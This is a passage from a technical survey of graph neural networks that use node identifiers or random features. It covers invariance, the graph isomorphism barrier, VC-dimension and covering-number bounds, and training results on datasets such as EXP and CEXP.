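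There is also no general algorithm for checking whether a network is key-invariant. Soeteman and colleagues prove this for networks with maximum aggregation and piecewise linear functions with jumps, and the same argument covers ReLU networks with sum aggregation. The check is possible in principle for a single graph, because the output of a ReLU network on a fixed graph is a piecewise linear function of the identifiers. But a network that is invariant on one graph may not be invariant on another.

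### The graph isomorphism barrier

Jumps remove the obstacle of continuity, but Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove in their 2024 paper that an identifier-invariant network that runs in polynomial time cannot be universal "unless graph isomorphism is NP-complete". Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same up to renumbering. It belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP.

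The argument for the theorem uses an invariant function that gives two graphs the same number exactly when one is a renumbered copy of the other. Suppose a network computes this function accurately enough to tell the numbers apart. We can then test whether two graphs are isomorphic by giving the nodes of each graph any distinct identifiers, running the network on both and comparing the outputs. If the network runs in polynomial time, so does this test, which puts graph isomorphism in the class P.

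The natural condition is therefore "unless graph isomorphism is in P", which is what the paper's own proof establishes. The published condition, that graph isomorphism is NP-complete, is much stronger and does not follow from the proof, because a problem in P can be NP-complete only if P equals NP. It is also unlikely to hold, since it would make the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes built on top of NP, collapse to its second level.

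Whether graph isomorphism is in P still appears to be open. A proof that it is not would also prove that P differs from NP, a question that was unresolved on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). In 2015, László Babai announced an algorithm for graph isomorphism that takes quasipolynomial time, about $2^{(\log n)^c}$ for some constant $c$, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of AI-produced results in theoretical computer science as of October 2026. One concerns the complexity of Weisfeiler-Leman refinement, but judging by their titles, none gives a polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism.

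Even with the corrected condition, the theorem's significance depends on which functions "universal" covers. If it covers every invariant function, the earlier counting argument shows that no family of polynomial-size networks, invariant or not, can be universal, and that argument does not depend on graph isomorphism. If it covers only functions that have a polynomial-time algorithm, the barrier no longer exists. A sufficiently general network can use the identifiers to write down the adjacency matrix and then run the algorithm on it. The result is the same for every assignment of identifiers because the function does not depend on the numbering.

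The barrier does apply to designs that enforce invariance whatever the weights. Suppose an architecture first computes a summary of the graph that does not depend on the identifiers, and an ordinary neural network then learns from this summary. The network can learn any invariant function only if non-isomorphic graphs have different summaries. Comparing summaries would then decide graph isomorphism, so computing them in polynomial time would put the problem in P. Random features avoid this consequence because two passes over the same graph generally produce different summaries, so a mismatch does not show that two graphs are non-isomorphic.

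The barrier is not serious for molecules. Eugene Luks showed in 1982 that graph isomorphism can be tested in polynomial time if each node has at most a fixed number of neighbours, and atoms form only a few bonds.

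## How many more training examples do identifiers demand?

There are 60 different ways to number the nodes of a hexagon from 1 to 6. A network whose output depends on the identifiers can give each numbered hexagon its own answer, so what it learns from one need not carry over to the other 59. Learning theory uses this fact to estimate how many training examples a network needs. The simplest estimates count the inputs that a class of networks can treat separately. Finer ones group inputs so similar that the network has to give them nearly the same answer.

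### Two graphs become seventy

The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which a class of models can assign yes-or-no labels in every combination. Rules of the form "yes if $x$ is greater than $t$" can label any single number yes or no, depending on $t$. Given two numbers, such as 3 and 5, no $t$ labels the smaller yes and the larger no, so the VC dimension is 1. Rules of the form "yes if $x$ is between $s$ and $t$" can produce all four combinations on two numbers, but on three numbers they cannot label the outer two yes and the middle one no, so their VC dimension is 2.

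Plain message-passing networks always give the hexagon and the two triangles the same answer, so their VC dimension on these two graphs is 1. Pellizzoni and colleagues proved that, for networks with identifiers, the VC dimension equals the number of different graphs once the nodes carry their identifiers. Two such graphs count as the same if they have the same edges between the same identifiers.

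There are $6! = 720$ ways to assign the numbers 1 to 6, but some give the same numbered graph. The hexagon has 12 symmetries (six rotations, each with or without a reflection), which leaves $720/12 = 60$ versions. Each triangle has six symmetries and the two triangles can be swapped, so the pair has $6 \times 6 \times 2 = 72$ symmetries. That leaves $720/72 = 10$ versions, for a total of 70 inputs from the two graphs.

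The VC dimension is at most 70 because any 71 inputs include at least two that are the same numbered graph, and the network gives both the same label. It is at least 70 because colour refinement separates all 70 numbered graphs, and a large enough network can give each of them any label.

Vasileiou and colleagues give a version of the earlier VC bound with explicit constants. With $N$ training examples and probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected error exceeds the training error by at most

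$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(eN/d)}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

A class that could tell our two graphs apart but ignored the numbering would have $d = 2$. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, the formula requires about 5,200 examples when $d = 2$ and about 128,000 when $d = 70$.

Both figures are far too high for this task. Suppose each example is one of the two graphs with equal probability, with its nodes numbered at random. After 200 examples, a lookup table of every numbered graph seen so far would contain more than 90% of new examples. The formula gives such large numbers because it is a worst-case bound.

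### How the count grows

The count soon exceeds the size of any possible training set as graphs grow. An arbitrary ordering of $n$ nodes multiplies the number of graphs by up to $n!$, and giving each node a random value from a set of $C$ numbers multiplies it by up to $C^n$. The table shows the counts for graphs without features, with $C = 100$ as in Sato and colleagues' experiments.

| Nodes | Different graphs | With an arbitrary ordering | With 100 random values |
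|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 156 | 32,768 | $4.6 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 10 | 12,005,168 | $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ | $9.7 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 20 | $6 \times 10^{38}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{57}$ | $6 \times 10^{78}$ |

Gonon and colleagues note that random values from a continuous range give infinitely many versions of a single graph. The VC dimension is then infinite too.

Node features reduce the number of versions of each graph if the identifier scheme uses them. In a molecule with six carbon atoms, two oxygens and one nitrogen, numbering all nine atoms together allows $9! = 362{,}880$ assignments. Numbering the atoms of each element separately allows only $6! \times 2! \times 1! = 1{,}440$, and each atom still has a unique combination of element and number. A canonical ordering, computed from the graph itself, adds no versions.

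Looking at small pieces of a graph also helps. To detect a pattern such as a triangle, Pellizzoni and colleagues cut out the surroundings of every node, number each piece separately and run a network on all the pieces. They count the pattern as present if the network detects it in any piece. The VC dimension is then at most the number of different numbered pieces. If every node has three neighbours, a piece consists of a node, its three neighbours and any edges among them. Such pieces have only 23 numbered versions, however large the graph is, whereas there are about $10^{24}$ numbered graphs of 20 nodes in which every node has three neighbours.

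### Networks of ordinary size

The theorem assumes networks that can make every distinction colour refinement makes. Pellizzoni and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because the number of weights may have to grow exponentially with the size of the graph. For smaller networks they refer to a bound in *WL meet VC*, and it gives a very different picture of what identifiers cost. For ReLU networks with $L$ layers and $P$ weights, on graphs in which colour refinement produces at most $u$ colours, the VC dimension is at most of order

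$$L\,P\,\log(2uP).$$

Identifiers affect this bound only by increasing $u$. In a graph of 1,000 nodes that all look alike, $u$ rises from 1 to 1,000. For a network with four layers of width 64, which has 33,089 weights by Vasileiou and colleagues' formula, this raises the logarithm from 11.1 to 18.0 and the bound by a factor of about 1.6. The bound also holds for real-valued features, so it stays finite for continuous random values.

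A factor of 1.6 is much less worrying than $1{,}000!$, but the bound is over a million even without identifiers, so it guarantees nothing for a dataset of a few thousand graphs. A finite bound also requires some limit on the graphs. *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (2024) proves that even networks with a single layer and a single weight have infinite VC dimension on graphs of unbounded size.

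### Inputs that are nearly the same

Counting treats two inputs as completely separate even if they differ only slightly. But if a network's output changes slowly as its input changes, the network cannot label similar inputs independently. The covering number measures how many substantially different inputs there are. It is the smallest number of points such that every input lies within a distance $r$ of one of them. For $r = 0.1$, the interval from 0 to 1 has covering number 5, with points at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

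Suppose each node of the hexagon or of the two triangles draws a random number between 0 and 1. There are infinitely many possible inputs. If we round every number to the nearest of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, only 2,135 distinct inputs remain after accounting for symmetries, 1,505 for the hexagon and 630 for the two triangles. Rounding changes each number by at most 0.1. So if a network's output never changes by more than twice the largest change in a random number, its answers on these 2,135 inputs determine all its other answers to within 0.2.

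Pellizzoni and colleagues use this idea to bound the gap for networks that are Lipschitz, which means that the outputs on two graphs differ by at most $K$ times the distance between the graphs. The distance could be, for example, the number of edits that turn one graph into the other. Apart from a term that vanishes as the number $m$ of training graphs grows, the gap is at most

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/\alpha + 1)\,\mathcal{N}}{m}}$$

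for every $\alpha > 0$. Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the number of points needed to cover the training graphs, with their identifiers, at an average distance of $\alpha\gamma/4K$, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the network must get an answer right for it to count fully.

If $K$ is very large, this distance is so small that every numbered graph needs its own point, and we are again counting numbered graphs. One point can cover many graphs when $K$ is small, so this bound can be much lower than the VC bound. Identifiers make it harder for one point to cover many graphs. For example, two molecules that differ in one atom are one edit apart without identifiers, but if somebody numbers them independently, most of their atoms no longer match.

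On NCI1, a collection of molecules, Pellizzoni and colleagues needed 0.09 points per molecule without identifiers and 0.705 with random ones, both at a distance of 0.05. So with identifiers, most molecules have no close neighbour in the dataset. Even with the lower ratio, the formula gives a bound above 1, the largest the gap can be. The bound is therefore useful for comparing ways of assigning identifiers, but not for predicting the error.

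### Multiplying graphs by noise

Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Using Random Noise Equivariantly to Boost Graph Neural Networks Universally*, keep the graphs and the random values apart. Their bound on the number of examples is of order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(N_G\,N_Z\,\ln N_Y + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $N_G$, $N_Z$ and $N_Y$ are the covering numbers of the graphs, the random values and the outputs. Without random values $N_Z$ is 1, so $N_Z$ is the factor by which they raise the main term.

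The product comes from a table whose rows are the $N_G$ typical graphs and whose columns are the $N_Z$ typical sets of random values. Each cell holds one of $N_Y$ outputs, so there are $N_Y^{N_G N_Z}$ ways to fill in the table, and every network in the class is close to one of them. The number of examples needed to choose among these candidates grows with the logarithm of their number, which is $N_G N_Z \ln N_Y$.

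The random values must be covered to within a distance of $\varepsilon/(12\,C_\ell\,C_Z)$, where $C_\ell$ limits how strongly the loss responds to the output and $C_Z$ limits how strongly the output responds to the random values. (The published theorem has the failure probability $\delta$ in place of $\varepsilon$, but the proof gives $\varepsilon$.) With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and both constants equal to 1, the distance is 1/120, and each random number needs 60 points. Six nodes with one random number each therefore need $N_Z = 60^6$ points, or about 47 billion.

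The product is also too large, because it ignores the symmetries of the graphs. At a distance of 0.1, it gives $2 \times 5^6 = 31{,}250$ cells for the hexagon and the two triangles, although 2,135 points are enough.

Several random numbers per node make the nodes easier to tell apart, so the network can be less sensitive to each number. But the extra numbers also increase the exponent in this bound. With $n$ nodes and $C$ numbers per node, $N_Z$ is $5^{nC}$ at a distance of 0.1.

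Symmetry lowers $N_Z$. Channel $k$ consists of the $k$-th random number of every node. If reordering the channels never changes the output, two sets of random values count as close whenever some reordering brings them close together. Wang and Zhang state without proof that this divides $N_Z$ by exactly $C!$, the number of ways to order the $C$ channels, but a small case contradicts this. With one node, two channels and a distance of 0.05, each number needs ten points, so the covering number without the symmetry is $10 \times 10 = 100$. With the symmetry, (0.15, 0.85) and (0.85, 0.15) are the same point. The 90 points with unequal entries merge into 45, but the ten with equal entries remain separate, so the total is 55 rather than $100/2! = 50$.

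The ratio approaches $1/C!$ as the distance shrinks. It is also close to $1/C!$ when there are many nodes, because two whole channels then rarely coincide. For six nodes, two channels and a distance of 0.1, the ratio is 0.50003. The error in the theorem therefore makes little practical difference.

A greater problem is that $C!$ is small compared with $N_Z$. With 20 nodes and 16 channels, the smallest number of channels in Wang and Zhang's experiments, $5^{320}$ is about $10^{224}$. Dividing by $16!$, about $2 \times 10^{13}$, still leaves more than $10^{210}$. This symmetry may well help in practice, but we can't tell from the bound by how much.

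Larger sets of symmetries reduce $N_Z$ further. If the output is the same for every assignment of identifiers, all assignments count as one and $N_Z$ is 1. Full invariance would thus remove the need for extra training examples, but in continuous networks it can also remove the benefit of identifiers.

### What training changes

All these bounds apply to the worst network in the class, while training picks one particular network. With identifiers, the class includes networks that memorise every numbered training graph, as well as networks that work for any numbering, like the earlier one that counts identifiers. The bounds do not depend on which kind gradient descent tends to find.

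In *Graph Representational Learning*, Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025) replaced a growing share of the labels in three molecular datasets with random ones, and each time trained the same kind of network, without identifiers. The training loss still went to zero, but the error on unseen graphs rose sharply. The VC dimension was the same throughout, so it can't explain why the network generalised well with the real labels and badly with random ones.

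The theory of Pellizzoni and colleagues assumes that each training example comes with one assignment of identifiers, but in practice people often draw a new one on every pass through the data. One labelled hexagon can then supply all 60 numbered versions, which takes about 281 passes on average. The extra versions take computing time but need no additional labels. Pellizzoni and colleagues point out that the VC dimension would fall to that of an invariant model if training covered every version. However, a graph of 20 nodes without symmetries has $20!$ versions, so training can cover only a tiny sample of them. They leave open how well a network generalises from such a sample.

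The counts also don't apply to predictions about the nodes of a single large graph, where only some nodes have labels. *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the bound there depends on how the network combines node features along the edges, not on the number of distinguishable graphs. Random features would enter the bound as additional columns of the feature matrix.

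### Learning simple operations on random features

Learning a simple enough target may take far fewer examples than learning the whole class. Puny, Ben-Hamu and Lipman (2020), in *Global Attention Improves Graph Networks Generalization*, take this approach for networks that redraw their random features on every pass. They add an attention layer that gives each node a weighted sum over all nodes of the graph. For 1,000 nodes, a full table of weights has a million entries. Their low-rank version stores two tables with 30 columns each, 60,000 entries in total, and never computes the full table.

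The random features provide a way to write a whole matrix into the node vectors. Let $R$ be the table of random features, with one row for each of the $n$ nodes and $k$ independent columns of mean 0 and variance 1. The rows of different nodes are then nearly perpendicular, so

$$\frac{1}{k}RR^\top \approx I \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{k}(AR)R^\top \approx A.$$

One round of message passing computes $AR$, so products of node vectors approximate the entries of the adjacency matrix $A$. With 400 random numbers per node, the typical error in an entry is 0.05.

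The attention layer can multiply matrices stored in this form. Puny and colleagues show that it can therefore simulate 2-FWL, a version of colour refinement on pairs of nodes that distinguishes the same graphs as the refinement on triples described earlier. To update the pair $(i, j)$, 2-FWL takes every node $k$ and combines the entries for $(i, k)$ and $(k, j)$. For example, $\sum_k A_{ik}A_{kj}$ counts the common neighbours of $i$ and $j$. For two adjacent nodes, this count is 1 in the triangles and 0 in the hexagon.

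The learned parts of the network only have to compute monomials, which are products of powers of their inputs, such as $x_1^2 x_2$. For a monomial of degree at most $q$ in $D$ variables, gradient descent on a wide two-layer network needs a number of examples of order

$$\frac{(q^2+1)^{(q+1)/2}\,c_{q,D} + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This bound is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and has no factor that counts the possible assignments, but it isn't polynomial in the size of the graph. The first factor is about 11 for degree 2 but $2 \times 10^{27}$ for degree 20, and a complete 2-FWL step can require degrees as high as the number of nodes. Puny and colleagues describe the bound as exponential in the graph size, and they do not work out how fast $c_{q,D}$ grows. The guarantee also requires training each part of the network separately. The result is encouraging for tasks that need only low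 degrees, such as counting common neighbours, but it doesn't mean that every graph property can be learned from few examples.

In the PATTERN dataset, the network has to mark the nodes of a pattern hidden in a random graph. The dataset's random node features never change. The table compares test accuracy with these fixed features to test accuracy with features redrawn on every pass.

| Network | Fixed | Redrawn | Redrawn, with attention |
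|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 50.49% | 85.04% | 85.23% |
| GCN | 71.89% | 74.89% | 84.12% |
| GAT | 78.27% | 81.80% | 85.91% |
| GIN | 85.39% | 85.76% | 86.77% |
| GatedGCN | 85.56% | 85.85% | 85.94% |

Redrawing the random features helped every network without attention, by 0.3 to 35 percentage points. GCN with attention scored slightly higher with fixed features, at 84.55%, although Puny and colleagues write that redrawing improved all the models. Attention helped GCN more than redrawing did, raising its accuracy by about 13 points with fixed features. Every network used random features, so the experiment supports redrawing them but can't show whether using them helped.

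### When extra power gets in the way

Maskey and colleagues ask when a more powerful network generalises worse. They assume that similar graphs tend to have the same label, where "similar" refers to some particular structure, such as the number of short cycles around each node. Their distance compares the computation trees of two graphs after adding the relevant counts to the node features. In simplified form, their bound is

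$$\text{test error} \leq \text{training error} + O\!\left(\frac{\text{complexity}}{N^{2a}} + \xi\right),$$

with $0 < a < 1/4$. Here $\xi$ is the distance from the training set to the test graph that is furthest from it.

Suppose the labels depend only on the numbers of cycles with three and four nodes. A network that receives these counts compares graphs by the information that determines their labels. If we add the counts of cycles with five, six and seven nodes, graphs that were close can move apart even though their labels don't depend on the longer cycles. The distance $\xi$ can only grow, and the bound gets worse. A network with less information than it needs doesn't have this problem, but it may be unable to fit the training data.

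They tested this on random graphs and labelled each graph by whether its number of three- and four-node cycles was above the median. Every network reached more than 99% accuracy on the training graphs. On unseen graphs, the plain network scored 84.9%, the one given exactly the relevant cycle counts scored 97.9%, and the one given counts of cycles with up to seven nodes scored 96.6%. The most powerful network, which updates pairs of nodes, scored 84.5%.

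The drop from 97.9% to 96.6% is the cleanest evidence that unnecessary information does harm, and it is small. The much larger difference between the networks with the right counts and the most powerful network may also be because the networks with the right counts receive the quantities that determine the label. The most powerful network has to learn those quantities from the training graphs, and its power alone did not help it do so. Maskey and colleagues say that their bounds are not tight, and the values are around 10,000 for an error that cannot exceed 1.

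Their theorem covers only features that the graph determines, so it does not apply to arbitrary identifiers, and the main experiments include no random features. But the same reasoning suggests that identifiers are an especially bad case. If the training set contains the hexagon numbered 1-2-3-4-5-6 and the test set contains it numbered 4-1-6-2-5-3, no node has the same neighbours in both. A distance that includes the identifiers therefore places the two copies far apart, even though they are the same graph and must have the same label. An arbitrary numbering is also never relevant to the label, whereas longer cycles might be.

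## What happens in training on tasks that need identifiers?

Researchers test how well networks learn to use identifiers by training them on artificial tasks that plain message-passing networks cannot solve, so any success must come from the identifiers. Abboud and colleagues built the EXP dataset for this purpose, and several later papers reuse it.

EXP has 600 pairs of graphs. Each graph encodes a logical formula, and the network has to decide whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. Exactly one formula in each pair is satisfiable. Colour refinement cannot distinguish the two graphs, so a plain network gives both the same answer and scores exactly 50%.

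### A ring cut in two

The smallest pair uses four variables, A, B, C and D. In the unsatisfiable formula, the clauses "not A or B", "not B or C", "not C or D" and "not D or A" force all four variables to be equal. Four more clauses contradict this by forcing A to differ from D and B to differ from C. In the satisfiable formula, the first group of clauses only makes A equal to B and C equal to D, so setting A and B to true and C and D to false satisfies the formula.

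The graph has a node for each variable and a node for its negation, joined by an edge. It also has a node for each clause, with edges to the variables or negations in that clause. In the unsatisfiable formula, the first group of clauses links the variables into a single ring of 12 nodes. In the satisfiable one, it links them into two rings of six. This is a larger version of the hexagon and the two triangles, with four extra clause nodes. The clause nodes don't help to tell the graphs apart, because in both graphs every variable node has one variable node and two clause nodes as neighbours, and every clause node has two variable nodes.

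The other cores have six or eight variables. To add variety, Abboud and colleagues attach a random satisfiable formula with its own variables to both graphs of a pair. The added formula never changes the answer, so a network can solve EXP by recognising six small graphs, which are the same in the training and test data. EXP is therefore a good test of whether training can use identifiers at all, but a weak test of whether the result carries over to new structures.

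### Ten epochs or a hundred

The networks with random features had eight rounds of message passing and 64 random numbers per node. Abboud and colleagues divided the data into ten parts, or folds, and tested on each fold after training on the others.

| Network | Mean test accuracy on EXP |
|---|---|
| Plain network | 50% |
| Random features, four distributions | 96.6% to 98.0% |
| Third-order network, all triples of nodes | 99.7% |
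| Hierarchical network, connected triples only | 50% |
| Provably powerful graph network (PPGN) | 50% |

The last two results show that theoretical power can be of little use in practice. The hierarchical network uses only triples that form a connected piece of the graph, but the cores differ in the other triples. PPGN, which works on pairs of nodes, can separate the graphs in theory, but Abboud and colleagues could not get its accuracy above 50% even on the training data. They suspect that it needs far more examples.

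The third-order network needed about 10 epochs, or passes through the training data, while the networks with random features all needed more than 100. Abboud and colleagues explain the delay by arguing that a network with random features must first learn to detect the graph's structure using the random values, and then become robust to changes in those values. The third-order network receives the same input every time, so it only has to learn to detect the structure. No experiment in their paper isolates the second step, but Bechler-Speicher and colleagues found that networks converge faster on EXP with their ICON penalty, which fits this account.

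Counting epochs understates how much computation the third-order network needs, because each of its epochs involves much more work. Abboud and colleagues write that, for a graph of 50 nodes, it requires 1,254,400 "parameters" and the network with random features only 3,200. These figures count the numbers stored in one layer, not the learned weights. The third-order network stores a vector of 64 entries for each of the 19,600 sets of three nodes, and the network with random features stores one for each of the 50 nodes. The number of learned weights does not depend on the size of the graph. Nerem and colleagues rebuilt the network with random features, and their version has 72,354 weights.

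With the same number of layers, the third-order network updates 392 times as many vectors per epoch as the network with random features. Ten epochs of the third-order network update as many vectors as 3,920 epochs of the other, so the network with random features can take more epochs to train and still need less computation.

### Settings and luck

The results also depended heavily on details of the set-up. Abboud and colleagues tried each distribution of random values with two activation functions: ELU, which keeps growing for positive inputs, and tanh, which levels off at both ends. The Xavier distributions scale the values to the size of the layer.

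| Random values | Accuracy with ELU | Accuracy with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 97.3% | 92.7% |
| Xavier uniform | 97.0% | 64.6% |
| Xavier normal | 96.6% | 63.0% |

The two lowest averages have standard deviations of about 20 points, which one would expect if training succeeded on about three folds in ten and stayed near 50% on the rest. A poor result with random features may therefore reflect an unlucky choice of settings, and the best results on EXP required what Abboud and colleagues call "delicate tuning". They also tried the common practice of lowering the learning rate during training, but this made convergence worse.

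Even with good settings, some folds took much longer than others to reach high accuracy. For a network with 32 random entries per node, the differences in accuracy between folds grew sharply at the start of training and began to shrink only after 100 epochs. They had almost vanished after 200 epochs, when every fold had reached near-perfect accuracy.

Using more random numbers per node does not seem to matter much here. In the replication by Nerem and colleagues, networks with 64 random numbers per node scored 97.90%, compared with 98.68% for those with only one. The extra numbers brought no visible benefit, though the gap is too small to show that using one is better.

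### Noise in place of node types

Real datasets usually contain some graphs that a plain network can tell apart and perhaps a few that it cannot. Abboud and colleagues imitate this with a second dataset, CEXP. Half of its 600 pairs are like those in EXP. In the other half, called CORRUPT, the satisfiable graph is a copy of the unsatisfiable one with a few extra edges, which colour refinement can detect. These edges add variables to existing clauses until the formula becomes satisfiable.

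The experiments varied how many of the 64 entries in each node's starting vector were random. The remaining entries recorded whether the node stood for a variable or a clause.

| Random entries | EXP half | CORRUPT half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | fails | learns with difficulty |
| 32 | perfect | perfect |
| 64 | 91% | below 60% |

The networks with 8 and 56 random entries also did well on both halves. The fully randomised network did badly on CORRUPT because it had lost the node types. The extra edges change which variables a clause contains, and without the types the network has to identify the clauses from the structure alone.

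The comparison therefore mixes two changes, since the fully randomised network has both more noise and less information. The loss of information seems to matter more, because 56 random entries did little harm as long as eight entries held the node type. A rerun by Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also supports keeping the original features. Their network reached almost 100% on CEXP with 64 random values per node added to the original features rather than replacing them.

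The plain network struggles on CORRUPT for a different reason. In half of the training pairs, the two graphs have opposite labels but the network gives them the same output, so no weights can classify both correctly. The unsatisfiable graphs in the two halves are of the same kind, and training on the indistinguishable pairs interferes with learning the rest.

Random features caused a similar conflict early in training. Every network that used them stayed at around 55% accuracy on CEXP for about 100 epochs before it improved. These networks had to learn to rely on the node types for half of the graphs and on the random values for the other half. The third-order network passed 90% within 25 epochs.

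Abboud and colleagues repeated both experiments with a quarter of the data, 150 pairs in each dataset, and trained for 1,000 epochs instead of 500. Every network converged more slowly, and those with random features fluctuated more. On the smaller version of CEXP, the initial difficulty lasted about 500 epochs. But each epoch had only a quarter as many weight updates, so 500 epochs contained as many updates as 125 epochs on the full dataset. This explains most of the extra delay. The greater fluctuation is better evidence that scarce data make it harder to learn robustness to the random values.

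### Renumbered copies of the same graphs

Pellizzoni and colleagues measured how many differently numbered copies of a graph a network must see before it handles a new numbering. They used circular skip link graphs, which are rings with extra edges between nodes a fixed number of steps apart. Two of these graphs with the same number of nodes but different skip lengths can differ in structure, yet colour refinement cannot separate them because every node has four neighbours. They also used graphs in which every node has three neighbours.

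The network had to assign each graph to one of two classes. The training data contained 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 renumbered copies of each graph, and the test data contained 1,000 further copies. The circular graphs had 17, 41 or 83 nodes, and the others had 16, 32 or 64. Every network fitted its training data perfectly, so the gap between training and test accuracy shows how much it had memorised particular numberings.

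With random values or an arbitrary ordering, networks needed several copies of each graph to generalise well, and the gap was larger for larger graphs. This agrees with the theory in direction but not in scale. A circular graph of 17 nodes has about $10^{13}$ numbered versions, so even 1,000 copies cover almost none of them. A network that generalises to new copies must therefore rely on features that many numberings share.

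Pellizzoni and colleagues also tested an ordering that the Tinhofer algorithm computes from the graph by repeated colour refinement. On the circular graphs, this ordering is canonical, so the network receives the same input for every copy, and one copy was enough for perfect test accuracy.

Such an ordering can even speed up training. Colour refinement needs five rounds to distinguish circular graphs of 41 nodes with one extra node attached. A plain five-layer network learned to distinguish them slowly and unstably, while a one-layer network with the computed ordering converged faster. On small sets of 14 and 15 molecules that require six rounds, the plain network did not come close to 100% accuracy within 1,000 epochs, even on its training graphs. The long delay on EXP therefore comes from changing the identifiers during training rather than from using identifiers at all.

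### Finding a pattern in a new graph

Recognising a renumbered copy of a graph is easier than finding a known pattern in a new graph. For each of four patterns, Pellizzoni and colleagues generated 1,000 30-node graphs in which every node had three neighbours, and half of the graphs contained the pattern. The patterns were rings of three, four and five nodes, and K₂,₃, in which two nodes share three neighbours. They trained on 900 graphs and tested on 100.

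The table gives training accuracy followed by test accuracy, in per cent. The ego-network variants process the surroundings of each node separately.

| Network | Ordering | 3-ring | 4-ring | 5-ring | K₂,₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | None | 50.1 / 49.0 | 50.6 / 45.0 | 50.1 / 49.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 |
| Whole graph | Arbitrary | 100 / 59.8 | 100 / 60.6 | 100 / 50.4 | 100 / 59.6 |
| Whole graph | Tinhofer | 100 / 62.0 | 100 / 61.4 | 100 / 47.0 | 100 / 62.0 |
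| Ego-networks | None | 100 / 100 | 74.2 / 73.6 | 92.3 / 89.4 | 74.1 / 74.2 |
| Ego-networks | Arbitrary | 100 / 100 | 99.6 / 93.2 | 99.4 / 90.6 | 97.0 / 71.6 |
| Ego-networks | Tinhofer | 100 / 100 | 99.4 / 99.6 | 99.8 / 99.6 | 100 / 100 |

On whole graphs, adding an arbitrary ordering let a network that could not otherwise fit the training data fit it perfectly, but the network learned almost nothing useful. Even the scores near 60% are weak evidence of learning, because guessing would get 60 or more of the 100 test graphs right about 3% of the time, and all five runs used the same test graphs.

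The Tinhofer ordering did no better on whole graphs, probably because it depends on the entire graph, so the same ring receives different numbers in different surroundings. When the algorithm orders each piece separately, identical pieces can receive identical numbers, and test accuracy rises to almost 100%.

The results with arbitrary orderings of the pieces also fit the counting argument. The small pieces needed for 3-rings have only 23 numbered versions, and test accuracy is perfect. The other patterns need pieces of up to ten nodes. A single ten-node piece without rings has 75,600 numbered versions, while the 900 training graphs contain only 27,000 pieces. Test accuracy on these patterns falls to between 71.6% and 93.2%.

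Differences in training may explain why Sato and colleagues' networks detected triangles in similar graphs, despite these failures on whole graphs. Sato and colleagues labelled every node, which gave them 20,000 labels from 1,000 graphs and showed the network where each triangle was. Pellizzoni and colleagues gave the network only one label per graph. Sato and colleagues also drew fresh random values on every pass.

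Their networks learned a second local property, the clustering coefficient, which is the share of a node's pairs of neighbours that are neighbours of each other. After training on graphs of 20 nodes, the area under the ROC curve was 0.811 on new graphs of that size and 0.852 on graphs of 100 nodes. Graph convolutional networks, which take a weighted average over neighbours, did somewhat worse but also held up at the larger size:

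| Task | 20 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 0.855 | 0.877 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.784 | 0.785 |
| Greedy dominating set | 0.769 | 0.769 |

Without random features, every score was 0.500. The triangle scores on the larger graphs are less impressive than they look. A random graph with three neighbours per node contains about 1.3 triangles on average, whatever its size, so only about 4% of the nodes in a 100-node graph lie in one. The area under the curve does not depend on this share, so a network with a score near 0.9 can still produce many more false positives than true positives.

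Bechler-Speicher and colleagues obtained a much worse result on triangles. They used 100 graphs of 100 nodes, grown one node at a time. Each new node was added with two edges, which tended to attach to nodes with many neighbours. Three architectures with random features scored between 71% and 75% on new graphs of this kind, no better than the 75% to 76% they reached with a constant feature. On graphs grown with three edges per new node, they scored between 53% and 59% with either type of feature.

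The same architectures did much better with the ICON penalty, so the data were not the obstacle. The networks may have done worse without it because the nodes in these graphs have different numbers of neighbours, which lets a network reduce its training error without using the identifiers. In the graphs of Sato and colleagues, all nodes look alike, so a network can reduce its training error only by using the random values.

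In a recent experiment, Nerem and colleagues varied the amount of randomness directly. The graphs had 24 nodes with three neighbours each, and the network had to decide whether a node has the maximum of ten nodes within two steps, counting itself. Each node drew one of several colours at random, and the network combined its predictions over one or more draws. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Colours | 1 draw | 16 draws | 64 draws |
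|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.5% | 59.3% | 63.4% |
| 8 | 62.6% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| 64 | 70.6% | 90.3% | 99.4% |

Eight colours are too few to make ten nodes all look different, yet 16 draws were enough for 88.1%. Many draws with repeated colours can thus partly replace one in which every node is unique. These figures are averages, though, and individual training runs varied widely. With eight colours and 64 draws, the error ranged from 1.3% to 25.7% across five runs that used the same graphs and differed only in their random seeds.

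## Do identifiers help or hurt on real data?

On artificial tasks such as EXP, a network has to use the identifiers to do better than guessing. Real datasets rarely require this, and most experiments on them find that random or arbitrary identifiers lower the test score. The drop ranges from almost nothing to 67 percentage points, and papers that use the same data report drops of different sizes.

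### Four datasets that don't need identifiers

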